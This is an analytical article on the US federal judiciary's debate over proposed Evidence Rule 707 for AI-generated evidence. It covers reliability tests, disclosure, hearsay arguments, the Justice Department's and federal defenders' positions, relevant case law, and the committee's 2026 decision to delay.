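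Commenters and scholars disagreed about whether anyone must also be able to explain how a program reached its result. Under the Note, a court should usually find an unexplainable process unreliable, but the proponent can overcome this with evidence of how developers trained the program and validation studies showing a low error rate. In an article excerpted in the agenda book, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito would require a transparent method. They describe a system that seemed to recognise horses but had learned to detect a copyright tag in the corner of the horse photographs. An art program could make the same mistake with a gallery's watermark.

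Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, also excerpted there, would accept independent testing in place of a full explanation. They cite the AI textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in an untested aircraft with a detailed safety explanation or in one that has completed 100 safe flights. Testing could also have caught the horse error if someone had tried photographs without the tag, but testers have to think of the right variation. Feigenson and Carney also reported in 2025 that independent evaluations of AI used in the justice system were scarce, partly because developers kept their code secret.

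The redrafted Note would have judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether opponents and researchers could get access to it, for example through research licences. The Justice Department objected that a general academic test is "meaningless" for a forensic laboratory, because each laboratory must validate a tool with its own staff, equipment and conditions. That is a good argument for local validation, but it is not a reason to forgo outside checks. The department also feared that litigation would be unfair to crime laboratories, because one that successfully defended a tool could face the same challenge from the next defendant, while a single defeat might be used against it in every later case.

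The second redraft's Note is not entirely consistent on this point. It first says that convincing validation tests can sometimes take an expert's place. But for systems nobody can explain, it says the proponent can overcome the problem by showing "through an expert" how developers trained the machine. The Note leaves unclear whether an excellent independent study of such a system would be enough without an expert.

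### Notice and disclosure

An opponent needs information to test any of this. The published Note said only that the notice principles for expert evidence should apply. The Justice Department answered that the civil and criminal disclosure rules name Rules 702, 703 and 705 but not Rule 707, and that parts of them make little sense for software. A program has no list of qualifications, and a party using a commercial tool cannot know every case in which others have used it. The rules also do not say whether a party must reveal its earlier prompts. Capra thought the missing reference to Rule 707 was a formality that the civil and criminal committees could fix.

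NACDL wanted much more than notice, including the program's audit history, model parameters, known error rates, training data and source code. It gave the example of facial recognition, in which someone chooses and perhaps edits a photograph, selects a database, runs an algorithm and reviews the matches. An error at any stage can point to the wrong person. In *State v. Arteaga*, a New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that a defendant's request for details of the software and databases was relevant to the technology's reliability.

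The redraft adds a clause that admits the evidence only if the proponent gives "reasonable notice of the intent to offer" it, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. Capra modelled the clause on Rules 404(b) and 807, which leave the timing flexible. Roth wanted a good-cause exception because a defendant may discover only during trial that an expert is necessary.

The clause requires a party to announce the evidence but not to hand over the program's records. The redrafted Note addresses that indirectly, by making it relevant whether the opponent has received information comparable to what an expert would disclose. Since the proponent has to prove reliability, a vendor's secrecy could lead the judge to exclude the output. Grimm and Grossman suggested the less drastic option of letting the opponent examine trade secrets under a protective order. None of this would help with one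 of NACDL's complaints, that police use these tools to make arrests and never offer the results in court, because the notice clause covers only evidence offered at trial.

The clause also leaves a timing problem that the Justice Department had identified. Civil courts usually set an early deadline for naming experts and a later one for challenging their evidence. A party relying on software alone could therefore face a challenge after the deadline to name an expert has passed. The second redraft reduces this risk because most parties would know from the start that they need an expert, but a party relying on the exception would still face it.

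### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin proposed in 2026 to use hearsay law to deal with AI evidence. If courts treated AI output as hearsay, it would be inadmissible unless an exception applied. In his example of an officer repeating ChatGPT's accusation, the prosecution would have to find an exception for the testimony to be admitted.

Furman reported the committee's view that hearsay law probably does not apply to a process that nobody can cross-examine. Polenberg reached the same result from the hearsay rule's wording, which requires a statement by a declarant, meaning a person. He cited a 2007 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Washington*, for the principle that machine-generated data has no declarant. He accepted that the rule still covers human statements that a program repeats. If a chatbot quoted a neighbour's accusation, the accusation would be hearsay even though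 the chatbot's own analysis would not be.

The objection about cross-examination is only partly right. Roth noted that many AI systems can already answer questions. But their answers may not describe how they actually reached a result, so questioning them is a poor substitute for questioning an expert. The redrafted Note suggests that opponents could expose a program's inconsistencies in a manner "akin to Rule 806", the hearsay rule on challenging the credibility of an absent speaker. For example, the poster company could run the painter's program again and show the jury a different score.

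That would be useful at trial, but it would not settle which programs' output courts should admit. If hearsay law excluded the officer's ChatGPT answer, it would also exclude the output of a well-tested program unless courts made an exception for reliable programs. Courts would then need a test of reliability, which would reopen the dispute over Rule 702.

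## Whether a rule is needed now

Which test is right matters only if parties are offering AI conclusions without experts, or soon will. The Justice Department saw little sign of this and wanted no rule. Federal defenders, who represent federal criminal defendants unable to afford a lawyer, said it was already happening.

### The Justice Department's case for waiting

The Department of Justice, which prosecutes crimes and defends the government in civil suits, calls itself the nation's largest litigator. In a letter of 13 February 2026, printed in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, it argued that courts had coped with machine output for many years. It had seen a handful of anecdotal cases and some theoretical papers, but "few to no concrete examples" of the existing rules failing in real litigation. Without examples, it said, nobody could judge how common the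 problem was or write a rule to fit it. It preferred to let judges settle disputes as they arose, in the common law tradition.

The letter lists the rules judges can already apply. A party must authenticate machine output and show that it is relevant. If an expert relies on the output, Rule 702 applies. If a lay witness presents it, the other side can object that the testimony requires specialised knowledge. Judges also have wide discretion under Rule 611(a) over how parties present evidence. According to the draft minutes attached to Furman's report, Shapiro, speaking for the department on 7 May, said trial judges could use Rule 611 to decide when AI evidence needs an expert or other support. She also said that AI evidence without an expert was an anticipated problem that had not yet arisen in court.

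Rule 611 might let a judge require expert testimony, but it doesn't oblige the judge to do so, and it contains no test of reliability. One judge could insist on an expert for a facial recognition match, while another in the same courthouse could admit a similar match through the testimony of the officer who ran the search.

The department also argued that Rule 707 was redundant. If machine output needs an expert, the department reasoned, Rule 702 already applies, and if the output doesn't need one, Rule 707 by its own terms wouldn't apply either. It expected that the rule would "almost never apply" but that lawyers would still spend money arguing about it. The department thought the defenders supported the rule because they misunderstood how it would work.

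The weak point in this reasoning is the claim that Rule 702 already applies. The committee drafted Rule 707 because it doubted that. If the department is right about existing law, Rule 707 would mostly require judges to do what they should already be doing, and the harm the department predicted would come mainly from judges reading the rule too broadly.

The department had some reason to fear that. It cited decisions from four federal appeals courts allowing lay witnesses to introduce the contents of phones copied with Cellebrite. In one of them, *United States v. Williams* (2023), the Fifth Circuit wrote that every circuit to consider the question had agreed. Yet the department said some supporters of Rule 707 would apply it to those copies. It added that prosecutors typically use Rule 702 when a witness also interprets the data, for example by concluding that a gap in a log means someone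 deleted something.

That practice is reassuring, but the word "typically" allows for exceptions, and the letter gives no figures on how often federal prosecutors offer AI output without an expert. The department is better placed than anyone to count those cases.

### Other doubts about the timing

Polenberg and the National Association of Consumer Advocates also preferred to rely on existing rules, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked the committee to pause. Both associations still feared that parties would replace experts with software.

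In written testimony for the 15 January hearing, published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer the conclusions of generative AI without an expert. This supports the department's position, but a search limited to generative AI would miss DNA programs such as TrueAllele, as well as any ruling that a judge gave aloud and never wrote up.

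Committee member Siffert co-wrote an article about the rule in December 2025. It says a scenario in which machine output reaches a jury with no expert to cross-examine "can be reasonably anticipated". That is closer to Shapiro's description than to the defenders', although the article also says machine outputs are increasingly common in criminal investigations and civil litigation.

### What the defenders reported

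Owens answered the department in a letter of 15 January. She wrote that investigators and prosecutors already use machine-assisted tools to find patterns, estimate the probability of a match, classify material, and enhance or interpret recordings. She said that police witnesses, records custodians and case agents increasingly present the results in court, although they did not design or test the systems and cannot explain the analysis.

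Owens wrote that few cases are reported because judges often decide these questions at trial without a written opinion, and appeals courts never review them. This is plausible, and it weakens any argument from the lack of published cases, since the evidence could come in often without appearing in them. But Owens described kinds of evidence without naming a trial, so her letter does not show how often juries hear it or whether it has misled them.

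She thought that neither authentication nor Rule 403 could fill the gap. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value, but in her view it does not make anyone prove that the method works. Without a clear rule, a judge may treat a program's conclusion as expert opinion, as something a lay witness can report, or as a routine technical record.

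Owens was particularly concerned about proprietary systems. If a vendor keeps its training data and validation secret, nobody in the courtroom may be able to explain the result. She feared that judges would then admit the evidence without expert scrutiny, whereas under Rule 707 the secrecy would count against the party offering it.

On 7 May Owens told the committee that defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence, and she pointed to the examples in Capra's memorandum. Roth added that the law now allows a judge to admit Cellebrite's analytical conclusions through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny. Her point holds even if few judges have done so.

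Furman's May report names the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association among "many commentators" who thought it was time for a rule. The two organisations said parties were already presenting AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases, though the report cites no specific cases for either organisation's claim. Furman wrote that only "a few" commenters thought there was no problem to address yet.

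The City Bar supported acting now but wanted the published wording revised. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes the City Bar's complaint that the text was unclear for computers and web services, which can produce "both non-inferential and inferential outputs". Security footage, for example, involves no inference, but a program's identification of someone in the footage does.

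Some of the evidence that worries supporters is still to come. In the article excerpted in the agenda book, Feigenson and Carney mix current examples with future possibilities, listing programs that could identify people by their walk, read lips in silent footage or locate a gunshot from recordings.

### Gafford, Gogic and Gatlin

Capra's memorandum opens with three recent rulings, and each helps a different side less than it first appears to.

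In *United States v. Gafford*, the Eighth Circuit accepted a mail customer's testimony about her AirTag because she had tried it once and it had worked. Capra called this "exactly the kind of case that can happen" if nobody applies Rule 702's standards to machine learning. The ruling exposes a gap in how courts check reliability, because a court can learn very little from one successful delivery about how often a tracker reports the wrong address.

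*Gafford* is weaker evidence of a gap concerning AI. The *Texas Law Review* essay, which includes *Gafford* in its survey, found no use of AI in creating the evidence. The published version of Rule 707 might have covered the AirTag as a machine. The May 2026 redraft probably would not, because reporting a location is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision. A court could reach the same result in *Gafford* under the version that committee members now prefer.

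*United States v. Gogic* gives the department better support. The judge found that a general certificate was not enough for spreadsheets of intercepted messages. The government did not plan to call anyone to explain the source of the data, and said it lacked technical knowledge of how European police had captured and decrypted it. The defence had reports and letters from three proposed experts, who said among other things that the spreadsheets were not the original data. The judge suggested that someone with personal knowledge could provide the missing proof of accuracy.

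The safeguard worked, though perhaps partly because the defence had three people ready to challenge the evidence, which many defendants will not have. The judge also left the government a way to fix the problem that might fall short of Rule 702, because a police technician could explain where the files came from without knowing the decryption program's error rate. The defence alleged that AI was used, but the court made no such finding.

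The two rulings applied the same low standard in the same year and reached opposite results. That fits Owens's complaint about uneven treatment, but the evidence also differed. The AirTag's owner had at least tested it and could answer questions, whereas the certificate in *Gogic* contained almost nothing about how the spreadsheets were created.

In *Gatlin v. Welle*, the judge decided only that the lawsuit over police training could go forward, so the case shows neither a gap in the evidence rules nor a working safeguard. Capra acknowledged that the case was at an early stage but thought it raised the problem Rule 707 was meant to address. Rule 707 would have mattered if prosecutors had offered the match at trial, but it would not have prevented the arrest or the time in jail.

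So none of the three rulings involved a jury hearing a program's expert-like conclusion without an expert. The agenda book has clearer examples of how judges treat AI use when an expert does testify. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, an engineer concluded that a log-splitting tool was defective, then checked his finished report with ChatGPT. The judge admitted his testimony because it rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge excluded an expert's declaration because the expert had used AI to draft parts of it and had not caught the citations the AI invented.

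Capra took such rulings as evidence that *Daubert* suits AI. They also support the department's position, because the judges did not need a new rule. But each court could examine what a human expert had done with the software, and in a Rule 707 case there would be no such work to examine.

The *Texas Law Review* essay cites a closer precedent in a footnote. In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States*, a New York federal court suggested in 2021 that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not the underlying data. The court made much the same distinction as Owens and Roth, four years before the committee published its rule. But it only suggested this, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

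### The scholarly dispute over Rule 901(b)(9)

The essay discusses law professor Edward Imwinkelried's proposal to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) and have courts judge AI evidence by standards of reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) concerns whether the system that produced an item gives accurate results, while the other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate a particular item, such as a letter or a photograph. Imwinkelried argues that courts should not use the low standard for authenticity to decide whether a system is valid.

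Capra agreed that the provision was in the wrong place but advised against repealing it. He was concerned that parties might still need to authenticate readings from simple devices outside Rule 707, such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

To see what repeal would disrupt, the essay surveys federal opinions issued between January 2020 and 1 April 2026. A search for "901(b)(9)" produced 19 relevant cases, 12 civil and seven criminal. Almost all involved fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and satellite positioning, and none involved a scale or a blood pressure machine. The party offering the evidence used Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate it in only two cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned an obvious alternative, testimony from a witness who knows what the item is.

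Some judges nevertheless used the provision to check accuracy. A Mississippi court found certificates for data about a UPS truck's movements inadequate because they did not address the system's accuracy. In a Louisiana case about Google Earth pictures of a roof, the court relied on an earlier appeals decision that called for proof of Google Earth's reliability. These rulings support the department's claim that existing law can do some of what the proposed rule would do, but they also support Imwinkelried's criticism, since the judges were deciding reliability under a rule meant for authenticity.

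The essay concludes that the committee should keep Rule 901(b)(9) for now because of the May 2026 redraft of Rule 707. The published version could have applied to the evidence in all 19 cases, which would have made a separate accuracy check unnecessary where the evidence required specialised knowledge. The redraft answered the complaint about breadth by covering only AI. If the committee adopted it and repealed Rule 901(b)(9), a lay witness might present complicated data from an ordinary computer system with no check on its accuracy.

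According to a footnote in the essay, however, a judge could exclude the data under Rule 702 if understanding it takes specialised knowledge and only a lay witness presents it. This is close to the department's reading of the law, but the essay also finds that courts sometimes admit such data without an expert.

The survey offers only limited help on whether AI evidence is already a problem. Only one of the 19 cases, *Gogic*, involved an allegation that someone had used AI to create the evidence. That seems to support waiting, but the search covered only written opinions that mention Rule 901(b)(9) and, as the essay acknowledges, missed other uses of the rule. For example, it would not find a ruling that admitted a facial recognition match without discussing that provision.

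### The decision to wait

Before the May meeting, Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* described Rule 707 as the most prominent of a dozen proposals out for comment. On 7 May the committee agreed unanimously to continue the discussion in the autumn, focusing on the redraft that would ordinarily require an expert. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the advisers had agreed to "dramatically delay action".

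They agreed unanimously on the next step but differed on whether a rule was needed. Shapiro favoured more study but said the department would rather have no Rule 707, while Owens told the same meeting that a rule was not premature. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested asking technologists and lawyers to examine the draft. The criminal rules committee had held a similar small conference on one of its own proposals before publishing it.

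The delay does harm if the defenders are right, but little if the department is. The *Texas Law Review* essay puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029, which would leave judges to improvise for three more years. Waiting also had a practical advantage for people on both sides, because the committee had chosen a definition of AI before hearing from the technologists it wanted to consult.

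At the same meeting, the committee considered a deepfake amendment, which Furman's report says is not warranted, at least for now. The committee wants to perfect the draft and keep it ready in case courts start to need it. The report draws no conclusion about whether Rule 707 is warranted. It recommends no action "at this time" and says expert advice will help determine whether an amendment is necessary.

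The judges' survey that Overley mentioned also concerned deepfakes. Forty-five per cent of the judges replied, and very few had faced a deepfake challenge. The results don't show how often parties offer acknowledged AI output without an expert. The Justice Department was preparing another survey about fabricated evidence, for the administrative law judges who hear disputes over matters such as government benefits. A committee member asked why it wasn't surveying the government's trial lawyers. Kira Antell, who presented the department's plan, agreed that this would be a useful next step. Such a survey could test Owens's account directly if it also covered AI output offered without an expert.

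PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, a summary of the official notice, dates the autumn meeting to 15 October 2026, five months after the May vote. Lawyers for Civil Justice sent the committee *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, which describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are necessary and, if so, how to make them useful to courts and workable for litigants and companies.

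By early November, Law360 was reporting that officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules project, despite "vivid examples of AI's risks". It attributed the trouble to the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and the slow pace of rulemaking compared with changes in technology. All three objections had come up in the debate over Rule 707, but Law360 was describing the AI rules as a group, so its summary does not establish whether Rule 707 or the deepfake draft was closer to being shelved. The committee's own account may not appear for some time, since it published the draft minutes of its November 2025 meeting in the agenda book for the following May.

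If Rule 707 is shelved, the judiciary could still advise judges on AI evidence. The committee once considered amending Rule 611 to add safeguards for trials in which jurors question witnesses. Some Standing Committee members worried that a rule would encourage the practice, much as critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage parties to drop their experts. The committee instead sent its draft to the Federal Judicial Center, which put the safeguards in its handbook for trial judges. Well before 2029, a similar passage on AI could give judges questions to ask about a program. But it would not require judges to ask them, or require the party offering the evidence to prove that the program is reliable.
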